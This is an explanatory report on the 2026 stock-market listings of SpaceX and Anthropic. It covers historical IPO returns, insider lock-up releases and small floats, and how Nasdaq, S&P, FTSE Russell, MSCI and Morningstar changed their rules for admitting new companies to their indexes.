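Companies with sales below $100 million make up 56% of the sample but account for about 94% of its shortfall against the market. The 835 companies with sales of at least $1 billion trailed the market by only 1.8 percentage points. On sales alone, SpaceX and Anthropic belong in that larger-sales group, and its record gives little reason to expect a loss.

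Companies that were losing money when they listed did about as well as profitable ones against the market, but much worse against similar companies. Among companies with sales above $100 million, the loss-making ones trailed the market by 2.3 points and the profitable ones trailed it by 3.0. Ritter told Fortune (2026) that profit at the time of listing predicts later success less well than sales do. But when he compares each new company with an older one of similar size and valuation, the profitable companies come out 5.6 points ahead and the loss-making ones 5.8 points behind. HB Wealth's *Can SpaceX Break the Post Pandemic IPO Curse* (2026) relies on this second comparison to argue that profitable companies make the best listings. The second comparison tests the companies more fairly, but savers who hold index funds care more about the comparison with the market.

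Technology companies with sales above $100 million did better still, beating the market by 13.7 percentage points over three years. Even those that were losing money beat it by 11.1 points. But Ritter leaves 1999 and 2000 out of these figures so that the dot-com bubble doesn't dominate them, and those years matter if 2026 resembles 1999. The year a company lists can matter as much as the company itself. Companies that listed in 1999 lost an average of 48% in the three years after their first day's close, and those that listed in 2021, another boom year, lost 49%, according to AllMind's *IPO boom times are back*.

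A high price relative to sales is another warning. Ritter told Schwab that companies valued at more than 40 times their yearly sales "must get a lot of things right" to justify the price. On average, these companies trailed the market by 15.4% over three years, while those valued below 40 times sales beat it. At their offer prices, SpaceX was worth about 95 times its 2025 revenue and Anthropic roughly 40 times its revenue of the previous twelve months. Anthropic closed its first day of trading at closer to 50 times.

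This warning is weaker for Anthropic than for SpaceX. Like the CAPE, a ratio based on past sales makes fast-growing companies look overpriced, and Anthropic was worth only about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. But a young company with small sales can grow enough to justify a high ratio more easily than one already worth over a trillion dollars, so the historical average may make the prospects of both companies look better than they are.

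The largest listings have done badly in their first year. Among the ten US companies valued highest at listing, the median share fell 11% in three months and 26% in a year, according to Index.vn. Nationwide gives the same one-year median for a group of large listings, but an average loss of 7%, because Palantir, Arm and Lucid more than doubled. The median share in that group had fallen 58% at some point in the year. Several of these companies, including Rivian, Robinhood and DiDi, listed in 2021, shortly before the market fell, and neither source adjusts its figures for that. Bloomberg's *SpaceX, Anthropic, OpenAI Can Rewrite History for Megacap IPOs* (2026) cautions that the new companies may be too large and important for such comparisons to hold. Ritter's bigger samples are a better guide to the average result, but the large listings show how far a share can fall during its first year.

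### Are the buyers "exit liquidity"?

Critics of the listings often describe the public as "exit liquidity", meaning buyers whose money lets insiders sell before the price falls. Parekh compares index funds to force-fed geese, because their rules require them to buy.

The charge is mostly wrong about the offerings themselves. Nobody sold existing SpaceX shares in the offering, and Anthropic's early investors sold about $2 billion of theirs, or 0.13% of the company. If those shares were worth only $50 each, the sellers gained about $0.8 billion at the buyers' expense. Insiders in a hurry to get out would have wanted to sell far more, but the banks might have refused because heavy insider selling frightens buyers.

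The bigger transfer would come through the new shares. Anthropic sold 1.4 billion of them, including the private placement. If the old shares were worth $50 each, the formula gives a transfer of about $43 billion to existing shareholders. They would receive it only as a slightly higher value for the shares they still own, so it would not let them cash out, and they would lose it if the company spent the money it raised badly. Google, Nvidia and the other companies in the private placement would bear more than a fifth of the buyers' loss.

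The "exit liquidity" charge is stronger as a prediction, since insiders can sell after the listing. Cambridge Associates counts giving them that chance among the main purposes of the large AI listings, because companies that can raise such sums privately no longer list only to raise money. Lock-ups on Anthropic's shares begin to expire on 15 December 2026. If insiders then sell heavily, they will need buyers for far more shares than the offering contained. If the price later collapses, "exit liquidity" will be a fair description of what happened.

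Defenders of the listings reply that the public also misses gains when companies stay private. Anthropic raised money privately in May at a valuation of $965 billion. Six months later, its value at the offer price, excluding the cash raised in the listing, was about 43% higher, and the public could not buy shares directly during that rise. Companies now tend to wait longer before they list. The median age at listing was 8 years in the 1980s and has been 11 since 2001, according to Ritter. The median market value after the first day, in 2025 dollars, rose from $138 million in 1980 to about $1.6 billion in 2025. SpaceX, founded in 2002, fits this pattern. Anthropic was only five years old when it listed, but public investors had still missed a great deal of its growth.

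Ritter told Schwab that institutions now make up a much larger share of buyers in offerings and are less interested in companies with low revenue, which helps explain why companies now list later. The public also did worst on the companies that used to list young. If more companies listed while their sales were below $100 million, savers would get a few future giants early, along with many companies that fail. The average past return on such companies is a poor guide to what Anthropic's early shares would have earned, but nobody could have known in advance which company would do as well as Anthropic.

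Individual investors and index funds face this risk differently. The Miami Herald reports that 152 newly listed companies returned 388% on average over the long run, although 62 of them were at or below their offer price. Shopify and Palo Alto Networks account for almost a third of that average. An investor who picked a handful of the 152 would probably have missed both, while a fund that held all of them would have earned the average. The figures don't include a comparison with the market, so they can't show that buying new listings was better than owning older companies.

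Savers also shared in the gains made while AI companies were private, through listed companies that invested early. Amazon recorded a $50.5 billion increase in the value of its Anthropic shares in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to AllMind, and anyone with an S&P 500 fund owns a little of Amazon. Some pension funds also backed the AI companies directly. Most savers, though, owned far less of Anthropic than its founders and venture funds did.

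A company can list late and still leave public buyers room for large gains. Google was worth $28 billion after its first day of trading in 2004, and its parent company, Alphabet, is now worth more than $4 trillion. Nvidia grew from $600 million to over $4 trillion. Apple, however, trailed the market for its first 22 years as a listed company, Ritter told Schwab. Public buyers of SpaceX and Anthropic have much less room for gains on Google's scale. To match Google's growth since its first day of trading, Anthropic would have to be worth about $250 trillion, roughly eight times the yearly output of the US economy.

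## Small floats and the release of insiders' shares

Early investors sold little or nothing in the SpaceX and Anthropic offerings, so their main chance to sell comes as the lock-ups end. Until then, only a small part of each company's stock trades (4.9% for SpaceX). Some economists think that such a small float can push a share's price above its value, and that the price drops when the insiders' shares reach the market.

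### Why a company sells so little

Every new share dilutes the existing owners, so a company has little reason to sell more shares than it needs to raise the cash it wants. Selling even 5% of SpaceX was a record offering, and the banks had to find buyers for it. Many founders also want to keep control, but Elon Musk did not need a small float to keep control of SpaceX. He would hold about 82% of the votes after the offering, mostly because Class B shares carry ten votes each, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

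A high share price also helps a company that pays for things in shares. When it listed, SpaceX had an option to buy Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, for shares worth about $60 billion. The purchase would take 444 million shares at $135 each, but only 267 million at $225. If a small float lifts the price, the existing owners give up less of the company in such a deal. This gives SpaceX a possible motive for keeping its float small, but it isn't evidence that SpaceX did so for that reason.

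### How optimists can set the price

An investor who thinks a share is too expensive can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, ideally at a lower price. SpaceX's lock-up agreements bar early investors from selling, lending or hedging their shares, so short sellers have to borrow from the owners of the small float.

Harrison Hong, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong (2006) modelled the effects of small floats and lock-up expiries in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles*. Investors in the model disagree about what a company is worth. Pessimists cannot sell short, so they stay out of the market and do not affect the price. Optimists own the whole float, and because it is small, they are willing to hold it at a price close to their own estimate. When lock-ups end and more shares come onto the market, optimists will take on the extra risk only at a lower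 price. If the price falls far enough, pessimists start buying too.

Suppose a company has 1 billion shares. Optimists think each is worth $120 and pessimists think $60. Each group will buy 20 million shares for every dollar by which the price is below its estimate. If 50 million shares are on offer, the optimists buy them all at $117.50. If short selling were easy, the pessimists would sell borrowed shares until the price fell to $88.75.

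| Shares that trade | Price without short selling | Price with short selling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million (5%) | $117.50 | $88.75 | $28.75 |
| 400 million (40%) | $100.00 | $80.00 | $20.00 |
| 1,000 million (100%) | $70.00 | $65.00 | $5.00 |

The price falls in both cases as more shares trade, because investors want a discount for holding more of them. The difference between the two prices also shrinks, from $28.75 to $5. To remove the $28.75 difference, pessimists would have to sell 575 million borrowed shares, over eleven times the number then trading.

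The model also allows for speculation. Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth $100 but sees an even chance of selling it later for $120 to somebody more enthusiastic. The share is then worth $110 to that investor, who may knowingly pay more than they think the business justifies. A small float makes this more attractive because a few enthusiasts can buy all the available shares.

In the model, a float's effect on the price depends on its size relative to the optimists' money and appetite for risk, not on the percentage of the company it represents. SpaceX's 4.9% float was worth $86 billion at the offer price, more than most listed companies are worth. Optimists needed a great deal of money to buy those shares, so the low percentage alone doesn't show that the price was inflated.

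### Evidence from the dot-com years

Palm's listing in March 2000 came close to a controlled test of how a small float affects a share price. The technology company 3Com sold about 5% of Palm, its subsidiary that made handheld computers, and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders within months. Each 3Com share would bring its owner about one and a half Palm shares. Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $140, but it closed at $81.81.

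Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler (2003) calculated in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* that investors were valuing the rest of 3Com at about minus $22 billion. The mistake was obvious, but profiting from it meant selling Palm short, and Palm shares were hard and expensive to borrow. The gap narrowed over the following months as more Palm shares became available. The episode is unusually good evidence that a small float can inflate a price, because it doesn't depend on an estimate of what Palm was worth.

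In *DotCom Mania* (2003), Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson studied about 400 internet companies whose shares had returned more than 1,000% in the two years to February 2000, then lost all of that gain by the end of the year. They found that these shares were unusually hard to sell short, and that after lock-ups ended the shares trailed the market by as much as 33% on average over the longer run. They linked the crash to an unprecedented level of lock-up expirations and insider selling.

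That link is harder to establish than Palm's mispricing. Many internet companies had listed in late 1999, so their lock-ups ended in the spring and summer of 2000, just as investors were losing confidence in the industry. Some of the 33% may be due to that loss of confidence, which would have lowered share prices even if no insider had sold.

Outside a bubble the effect is much smaller. *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups*, by Laura Field and Gordon Hanka (2001), examined 1,948 lock-ups from 1988 to 1997. Over the three days around expiry, the shares fell by an average of 1.5% compared with the market, and average trading volume rose permanently by 40%. The falls were much larger at companies with venture-capital backing, because venture funds sold more aggressively than executives.

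*Valuation Uncertainty and Short-Sales Constraints*, by Panos Patatoukas, Richard Sloan and Annika Wang (2022), supports the same explanation. They found that newly listed shares fell most around lock-up expiry when they were hard to value and hard to sell short. SpaceX and Anthropic are hard to value, but companies of their size may be easier to sell short than the typical new listing.

Well-known individual cases look worse than these averages. Trefis' *SpaceX Stock’s Lockup* (2026) notes that Rivian's stock fell about 20% in a day after Ford disclosed that it would sell Rivian shares when the lock-up ended, and that Uber's stock hit a record low the day its lock-up expired. People remember such cases because the falls were large, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens.

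### Why a fall on a known date is puzzling

A company publishes its lock-up dates before it lists, so under Fama's efficient-market theory the price should already reflect them. If investors expected a share to fall on 15 December, they would sell it on the 14th. The fall would then come on the 14th, so they would sell on the 13th, and so on back to the day of the listing. Only a surprise should move the price on the day a lock-up ends.

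Trading costs partly explain why the predictable fall can persist. A trader who wants to profit from a 1.5% fall has to pay a fee to borrow the shares and loses a little on both the sale and the purchase. For a small new company, these costs can use up most of the gain, leaving too little to make the trade worthwhile.

Investors also know only how many shares insiders may sell, not how many they will. If insiders sell more than expected, the price should fall, but across nearly 2,000 companies such surprises should cancel out unless investors tend to underestimate the selling. In the model by Hong and colleagues, investors do so because they are overconfident. The optimists who own the float assume that insiders share their opinion and will keep most of their shares.

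### SpaceX's releases

SpaceX split its early investors into three groups. Employees and many other holders have a 180-day lock-up with early releases. A group of large investors agreed to wait longer, and Musk agreed to wait 366 days. The share numbers in the table are all upper limits and come from the prospectus, while most of the calendar dates come from Webull.

| Date | Shares freed | Holders | Condition |
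|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2026 | 911.5 million | 180-day group | Second-quarter results published |
| 6 August 2026 | 455.8 million more | 180-day group | Share price at least 30% above the offer price |
| 20 August and 9 September | 319.0 million each | 180-day group | None |
| 10 September | 59.1 million | Insiders in the 180-day group | None |
| 24 September, 9 and 24 October | 328.4 million each | 180-day group | None |
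| Autumn 2026 | 1.3 billion | 180-day group | Third-quarter results published |
| 8 December (planned) | 797.6 million | Rest of the 180-day group | None |
| Early 2027 (planned) | 351.9 million | Longer lock-up | Fourth-quarter results published |
| 18 March 2027 (planned) | 176.0 million | Longer lock-up | None |
| Spring 2027 (planned) | 351.9 million | Longer lock-up | First-quarter results published |
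| 17 May 2027 (planned) | 176.0 million | Longer lock-up | None |
| 12 June 2027 (planned) | 351.9 million | Longer lock-up | None |
| 12 June 2027 (planned) | 6.4 billion | Musk | None |
| Summer 2027 (planned) | 351.9 million | Rest of the longer lock-up | Second-quarter results published |

When a release depends on SpaceX's results, it comes on the second full trading day after the company publishes them, which gives other investors time to read the accounts before insiders can sell. However, Goldman Sachs, the lead bank, may let holders sell sooner than scheduled. Directors and other insiders also face a legal limit on how much they can sell in any three months.

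SpaceX's shares rose by half in their first three trading days, according to *Hedge Funds Are Positioning for an Estimated $19 Billion Index-Inclusion Trade* (2026). They later passed $225, then fell below the $135 offer price before any lock-up had ended, as Brown reported in *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO, spiked above $225* (2026). The drop from the peak was more than 40%. Efficient-market theory would predict a drop before the first release if investors sold ahead of a known date. But prices often drop after a surge for other reasons, and one company's shares can't show which explanation is right.

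The release of 6 August freed 911.5 million shares, more than the whole offering had contained. It more than doubled the number of publicly traded shares, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Brown had warned that the number could more than quadruple, but the prospectus doesn't support that. The release made the number 2.4 times as large, and the conditional release would have raised this only to 3.1 times.

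The conditional release almost certainly did not happen. It required a closing price of at least $175.50 on five of the ten trading days up to the results, and the shares were below $135 the day before the release. Holders of the shares it would have covered have to wait until 8 December, which more than doubles the release planned for that day.

By 6 December, SpaceX's release schedule had freed about 3.9 billion insider shares for sale. Including the shares sold in the offering, roughly a third of the company's shares could then be traded, about seven times as many as in June. At the offer price, the freed shares would be worth about $525 billion, six times what the offering raised. If the shares are overpriced, the loss insiders pass on to the public depends on how many of the freed shares they sell and at what price.

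### Anthropic's releases

Anthropic let some insiders sell immediately. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) takes the following schedule from the company's prospectus. These numbers are also upper limits.

| Date | Shares freed | Holders |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading, November 2026 | 315 million | Current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
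| 15 December 2026 (planned) | 303 million | Holders of Class A and Class N shares |
| 5 January 2027 (planned) | 303 million | Holders of Class A and Class N shares |
| 19 January (planned) | 353 million | Holders under lock-up |
| 2 February (planned) | 353 million | Holders under lock-up |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results (planned) | 1.7 billion | Holders under lock-up |
| About every two weeks after each later set of results (planned) | The rest, over the following year | Holders under lock-up |

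Class N shares have no votes and belong mainly to Anthropic's business partners. They generally turn into ordinary Class A shares when their owners sell them to outsiders, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

By 2 February, up to 2.75 billion of the roughly 13.4 billion outstanding shares could trade, including those in the offering. The offering was 8.4% of outstanding shares. The lower figure of about 6% is based on a larger total that includes shares Anthropic may still have to issue for stock options, employee awards and convertible notes.

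Parekh writes that restrictions on as many as 303 million Anthropic shares end on 15 December, six days before the company joins the Nasdaq-100. MarketWatch confirms the number and date. But insiders were free to sell another 315 million shares from the start, and nobody yet knows how many of those they sold. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, but many of the sellers would have been investors who had bought in the offering.

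At the 3 December price of $121.04, the 303 million shares are worth about $37 billion. JPMorgan expects funds that follow the Nasdaq-100 to buy more than $12 billion of Anthropic shares, according to Parekh. If the holders sold a third of the released shares in the days before the company joins the index, they could meet all of that demand.

The companies that bought 313 million shares in Anthropic's private placement, such as Google and Nvidia, have no lock-up on those shares. But US rules generally require investors to hold privately sold shares for at least six months before selling them on the market, unless the company registers them for resale.

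### How index funds buy part of what insiders release

Shares freed from a lock-up can add to a company's float, and index funds then have to buy more of it. The size of the purchase is roughly:

*purchase = (fund's size ÷ value of the index) × value of the newly counted shares*

If the US market's float is worth $70 trillion, about what Vanguard's estimates for Anthropic imply, a $1 trillion fund that tracks the whole market owns one-seventieth of every company's float. If the index provider adds all 303 million released Anthropic shares at $121.04 each, Anthropic's float grows by $36.7 billion and the fund has to buy one-seventieth of that, or about $524 million. Anthropic's weight in the fund would rise from 0.19% to 0.25%, assuming its float before the release consisted only of the shares in the offering.

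All index funds together would buy much more. *Hedge Funds Are Positioning for an Estimated $19 Billion Index-Inclusion Trade* reports an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that passive investors could eventually take about 28% of the shares in Anthropic's offering. If they took the same proportion of the 303 million, they would buy 85 million shares for about $10 billion. If the holders sold everything, other investors would still have to buy the remaining 218 million.

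Index funds usually make these purchases when the provider next updates its float figures, not on the day the lock-up ends. The amount they buy doesn't depend directly on how much insiders sell. Once an employee's shares leave the lock-up, they can count as float even if the employee keeps them. The funds then have to buy from other shareholders, which may push the price up.

The S&P Dow Jones Indices method generally excludes directors' and venture funds' shares from the float, even after a lock-up ends. When the lock-up on Musk's 6.4 billion SpaceX shares ends in June 2027, index funds that follow such a method will therefore not have to increase their holdings to reflect those shares. They will have to buy some of them only as Musk sells.

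### One release date or several

Lock-ups reassure buyers in a new listing. The listings adviser Lise Buyer described them in Fortune (2026) as a signal that the people who know the company best still believe in it. The traditional 180-day lock-up is a clearer signal than SpaceX's, which let some insiders sell after 55 days, or Anthropic's, which let some sell immediately.

The drawback of a single release date is that all the shares can be sold at once. For SpaceX's 180-day group, that would have been about 4.7 billion shares, more than seven times the number sold in the offering. Ali Perry, a lawyer at Mayer Brown who works on listings, told BNN Bloomberg (2026) that it was probably better for the market to avoid "one big lock-up cliff". Airbnb, DoorDash, Reddit and Snowflake also staggered or shortened their lock-ups, according to Fortune.

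Splitting up the releases does not reliably protect the price. Facebook staggered its lock-ups after its 2012 listing and its shares still did badly, according to Morningstar's *How SpaceX’s Tiered Lockup Aims to Help Post-IPO Trading*. They fell about 6% on the first release in August, when insiders became free to sell 271 million shares. But they rose about 13% in November on the day roughly 800 million more were released, probably because investors had feared more selling than took place. Snowflake's shares fell about 11% in the last week of its staggered schedule, according to Trefis.

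In the earlier example, raising the float from 50 million to 400 million shares lowers the price from $117.50 to $100, whether insiders sell the additional 350 million shares all at once or in seven equal batches. If they sell all at once, they receive $100 a share. If they sell in batches, they receive $115 a share for the first and $100 for the last, or $107.50 on average. Staggering the sales therefore earns them an extra $7.50 a share at the buyers' expense, provided that buyers don't anticipate the later batches.

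On the other hand, early releases lower an inflated price sooner. Somebody who buys after three batches have been released pays $110, rather than the $117.50 they would have paid while a single lock-up was still in force. Index funds can also get a lower price if they buy after some of the insiders' shares have been released, so their savers' returns depend partly on how long an index waits before it adds a new company.

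## The rules that decide when an index takes in a new company

Index providers write their own rules for admitting new companies, and most of them loosened theirs in the months before SpaceX listed.

### What each index requires

The table compares the rules for large new listings. They come from documents by S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026), Nasdaq (2026) and Morningstar (2026), from MSCI's *Large IPOs and Index Inclusion* (2026), and from FTSE Russell's *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026), which also covers the FTSE Global indexes. The dollar thresholds change with the market, and those shown date from December 2025 to May 2026.

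| Index | Waiting period | Size test | Profit test | Minimum float | Value counted for a small float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | At least 12 months | Minimum company value | Profit in the latest quarter and in the latest four combined | 10% | The float |
| S&P Total Market | About 5 trading days | S&P's fast-entry minimum | None | 10%, or a float worth about $11 billion | The float |
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days | As large as the top 40 members, about $100 billion | None | None | Up to three times the float |
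| Russell US | 5 trading days | Float of $17.5 billion | None | 5%, reached within 12 months | The float |
| FTSE Global | 5 trading days | Float of $13.5 billion | None | 5%, reached within 12 months | The float |
| MSCI | 10 trading days | Company worth $26 billion, float of $13 billion | None | Normally 15%, but large companies can enter with less | The float |
| Morningstar US | 5 trading days | At least the size of a small-cap company | None | 10%, or a float worth about $3.3 billion | The float |

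A company that passes every test can still be left out of the S&P 500. A committee chooses the members and also considers the balance between industries and how often the index changes, according to Indexology Blog's *Seasoning to Taste* (2026).

The profit test uses net income under US accounting rules, which can differ a lot from the profit of the underlying business. Anthropic's third-quarter net loss, for example, came mostly from the accounting charge on its convertible notes. While such notes are outstanding, a rising share price could keep Anthropic out of the S&P 500.

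### How the rules changed in 2026

Until this year, a newly listed company had to trade for three full calendar months before it could join the Nasdaq-100. It then usually had to wait for the annual review in December or for another company to leave. In February, Nasdaq (2026) proposed to admit a new company after 15 trading days if it would rank among the 40 largest members. No other company would have to leave, so the index could hold more than 100 companies for a time. Nasdaq also proposed to count unlisted shares when it ranks companies by size, which helps companies whose founders hold a separate class of shares. It adopted both changes in March, and they took effect on 1 May.

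The indexes now run by Morningstar already had fast entry. CRSP, the research organisation that created them, introduced it in 2011. But a company generally needed a float of at least 10%. From 27 April, CRSP's *Changes to Float Shares Investability Screen* (2026) allowed a smaller percentage if the float was worth at least about $3.3 billion. That let in SpaceX despite its low float percentage.

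Morningstar's *Big IPO Energy* (2026) describes this change as "principles-based, not event-driven". Two months earlier, though, Morningstar's *Unicorn IPOs Loom Large, Spurring New Thinking on Index Inclusion* (2026) said the expected listings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI had created "a sense of urgency" among index providers. Those listings may have influenced the timing of the change, even if the principle behind it is sensible.

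FTSE Russell's *Consultation for the Russell US Equity Indexes on the timing of IPOS* (2026) made the connection openly, naming the same three companies and estimating their weights. At the time, the Russell indexes added new listings once a quarter, and FTSE Russell proposed faster entry for the largest ones. It calculated that no US listing in the previous five years would have qualified. Rivian came closest in 2021, with a float worth $14.3 billion against a threshold of $16.5 billion.

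FTSE Russell (2026) introduced the five-day rule on 26 May, 17 days before SpaceX listed. It had also proposed waiving its requirements that the float and the public's share of the votes each be at least 5%, but the proposal got too little support. Instead, a company below either minimum can enter if the end of its lock-ups is expected to bring it above 5% within 12 months. SpaceX's float was just under 5%, so it appears to have needed this exception.

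The S&P 500's rules also came close to changing. On 30 April, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) proposed to cut the waiting period to six months for all companies. It also proposed to waive the profit test and the 10% minimum float for any company as large as the 100 biggest in the US market. It said strict rules might leave out companies that investors already owned and traded heavily, which would make the index a worse benchmark.

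S&P Dow Jones Indices rejected all three changes on 4 June. It concluded that size alone did not justify an exception and that the S&P 500 already covered enough of the market. It did ease the minimum float for its total-market indexes. A company with a float below the minimum can now enter if that float is worth at least a tenth of the 100th-largest company's market value.

MSCI changed nothing, because its indexes have had fast entry for large listings since 2007.

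### How the Nasdaq-100 weights a small float

Most of the criticism of Nasdaq concerned the way it weights companies with a small float. Before June 2024, the Nasdaq-100 had no minimum float and counted every listed share, including those that nobody could buy. Nasdaq then introduced a 10% minimum, but a company just above the minimum still counted at its full listed value. Since May 2026 the rule has been:

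*value counted = the smaller of (listed market value) and (3 × value of the float)*

The February proposal had used five times the float. The table applies each version to a company with $1 trillion of listed shares.

| Float | Value of the float | Rule from June 2024 | February proposal | Rule from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 billion | not admitted | $250 billion | $150 billion |
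| 9% | $90 billion | not admitted | $450 billion | $270 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $1,000 billion | $500 billion | $300 billion |
| 20% | $200 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $600 billion |
| 40% | $400 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion |

Nasdaq (2026) told critics that they had misunderstood the proposal. It said that the index had never been weighted by float and that the new rule would reduce the weight of companies with small floats. The table shows that the rule does reduce the weight of companies with floats between 10% and a third. But below 10%, it admits companies that the old rule kept out, and counts them at three times their float. SpaceX and Anthropic, the companies that prompted the dispute, both listed with floats below 10%, so the critics had the stronger argument about them.

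At the offer price, SpaceX's float is worth $86 billion, which is the value an index weighted by float would use, but the Nasdaq-100 counts it as about $259 billion. Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 own only a small part of each member, so the rule does not oblige them to buy three times as many shares as are available.

Between annual reviews, Nasdaq sets a new member's weight by comparing it with the next smaller and the next larger company:

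*weight = smaller company's weight + (difference between the two weights) × (new value − smaller value) ÷ (larger value − smaller value)*

Suppose the smaller company counts as $200 billion and has a weight of 1.0%, while the larger counts as $300 billion and has a weight of 1.4%. A new company that counts as $260 billion then gets a weight of 1.24%. Nasdaq uses this method to keep the members in order of size, since weights are not always exactly proportional to market value because of limits on the biggest companies.

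Nasdaq updates the float every quarter and counts locked-up shares only after the lock-up ends (Nasdaq, 2026). Until a company's float reaches a third of its listed shares, every $1 billion of newly released shares adds $3 billion to the value used to set its weight. A release of insiders' shares therefore raises a company's weight faster in the Nasdaq-100 than in an index weighted by float.

### When SpaceX and Anthropic join

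SpaceX listed on 12 June and Anthropic on 19 November.

| Index | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Morningstar US Total Market | 18 June, after the close | 25 November, after the close (expected) |
| MSCI | Late June (expected) | 30 November |
| Russell 1000 | About a week after listing | 11 December, after the close (planned) |
| Nasdaq-100 | 7 July | 21 December (planned) |
| S&P 500 | June 2027 at the earliest | November 2027 at the earliest |

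Morningstar (2026) confirmed its date for SpaceX, and Randewich reported that SpaceX was on course to join MSCI's indexes ten trading days after listing. Vanguard expected Morningstar to add Anthropic after its fifth trading day, 25 November. MSCI's date for Anthropic, 30 November, is earlier than the company's tenth trading day, 3 December.

Anthropic has to wait longer for the Russell 1000 and the Nasdaq-100 because it listed shortly before both indexes' December reviews. The providers prefer to make all their changes together, which keeps funds from rearranging their holdings twice in a few weeks.

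Anthropic's fifteenth trading day is 10 December, and it would normally have joined the Nasdaq-100 the next morning. But when the fifteenth day falls in the same month as a scheduled review, a company joins with the review instead if its seventh trading day is no later than the review's reference date. Anthropic only just met this condition, because its seventh trading day was 30 November, the reference date itself. It will therefore join on 21 December, after 21 full days of trading.

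If Anthropic had listed one day later, Nasdaq would have had to wait at least five more trading days after the review, until the end of December. SpaceX avoided this because its fifteenth trading day was 6 July, and the Nasdaq-100 has no review in July.

FTSE Russell has a similar rule for companies that list in the run-up to a review. Without it, Anthropic would have joined the Russell 1000 on 25 November. FTSE Russell had also planned to add SpaceX with a scheduled review, but SpaceX still waited only about a week, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026).

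The S&P 500 date for each company is only the earliest on which the committee could consider it. SpaceX was profitable in the third quarter of 2026 and could pass the profit test by next June, but OpenAI would fail it today.

### Whether savers gain from speed

Supporters of fast entry argue that an index should reflect what investors can buy. If it leaves out two of the country's ten most valuable companies, a fund that tracks it doesn't deliver the market return its investors were promised. Nasdaq adds that long waiting periods were meant to keep out small and little-known companies until investors had worked out what they were worth. Investors already know a company the size of SpaceX well, and so many of them trade its shares that the price should adjust quickly.

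The present situation is unusual, according to S&P's figures. At the end of 2025, the S&P 500 included all of the 100 biggest companies in the US market. It had included all of the 50 biggest at the end of every year since 2008.

Leaving a company out of an index matters less while its float is small. S&P estimates that a company with a float of $100 billion would make up about 0.18% of the S&P 500, and one with a float of $1 trillion would make up 1.76%. Leaving a company out could therefore matter more as insiders' shares come onto the market and increase its float.

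Delay can also be expensive when a company does well. Tesla was worth about $2 billion when it listed in 2010 and over $600 billion when it joined the S&P 500 in December 2020. It failed the profit test for most of that time. FTSE Russell (2026) argues for its own faster rule by comparing the dates when past listings joined the Russell indexes with the later dates when S&P added them.

Tesla is an exception, though. Most of the largest past listings fell in their first year, so a fund that waited 12 months would usually have bought at a lower price.

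The shares of SpaceX and Anthropic, the first two large listings under the new rules, followed opposite paths. Funds that bought SpaceX after the fifth day paid for at least part of its early surge, and the shares later fell below the offer price. Anthropic's shares hit their low the day before the fifth trading day and then recovered. Funds that follow the Nasdaq-100 will miss that recovery if the price holds until they buy.

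Fast entry also gives investors less time to find out what a company is worth. Anthropic will have joined most of these indexes before it publishes its first quarterly results as a listed company. Less evidence supports the profit test, since loss-making companies with large sales have done about as well against the market as profitable ones, though the test does keep out companies that might run out of cash.

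Keeping a large company out of the S&P 500 also puts it in the S&P Completion Index, which holds everything in S&P's total-market index except the members of the S&P 500. Savers often use funds that track the Completion Index to add small and medium-sized companies to an S&P 500 fund. An excluded company with a float of $100 billion makes up about 0.16% of the total market but 1.4% of the Completion Index. If its float grew to $500 billion, it would make up 6.4% of the Completion Index.

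For this reason, Vanguard expected that, of six of its funds, the one tracking the Completion Index would initially give Anthropic the largest weight, at 0.65% to 1.3%. If the S&P 500 later admits the company, that fund will have to sell all its Anthropic shares while S&P 500 funds buy the stock.

### What investors told the index providers

Nasdaq, FTSE Russell and S&P all kept respondents' names confidential, so the public mostly knows only which types of investor took each side. Nasdaq reported that asset managers and index fund managers mostly supported fast entry. Some wanted a wait longer than 15 days, and others wanted a shorter one. Several individual investors opposed the change in almost identical letters because they feared that index funds would have to buy unproven or overvalued shares.

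Support from fund managers is weaker evidence than it looks. If the index adds a company at too high a price, savers lose money, but the fund falls by as much as the index, so the manager's record of matching the index doesn't suffer.

Identical letters are weak evidence of how many people hold an opinion, although their argument can still be right. *Letter Type B*, a form letter that the SEC published, called Nasdaq's proposals "a fundamental departure from the index's role as a replicable benchmark". It objected to allowing less time for price discovery and to counting a small float at five times its value. Nasdaq later cut the multiple to three.

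In its published response to S&P, the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026) opposed all the proposed exceptions. Its most original objection was to the six-month waiting period. Lock-ups also usually last six months, so index funds would start buying just as insiders became free to sell. The group wanted companies to join the index only after the market had had time to set a price with the insiders' shares included.

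It also warned that trustees might have to reconsider index funds if S&P went ahead. Federal law requires those who manage $14 trillion of private-sector retirement assets to weigh the risk of loss against the alternatives, and state laws impose similar duties on those who manage another $6 trillion. A week later, S&P kept its rules but did not say whose arguments had persuaded it.

### Nasdaq's conflict of interest

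Nasdaq owns both the Nasdaq-100 and the exchange where SpaceX and Anthropic listed. It competes for listings with the New York Stock Exchange, and only companies whose main listing is on a Nasdaq exchange can join the index. Funds and other products with more than $800 billion in assets follow the index, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). Nasdaq can therefore offer a large company quick entry to the index, which the New York Stock Exchange can't.

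The New York Stock Exchange, which competes with Nasdaq for listings and so has an interest in challenging the new rule, publicly questioned it, according to LeoDex's *Nasdaq cuts Nasdaq-100 entry to 15 trading days, chasing mega-cap IPOs* (2026). Nasdaq says that the index has to represent the largest companies on its exchange, and that it consulted investors under its normal procedure before deciding.

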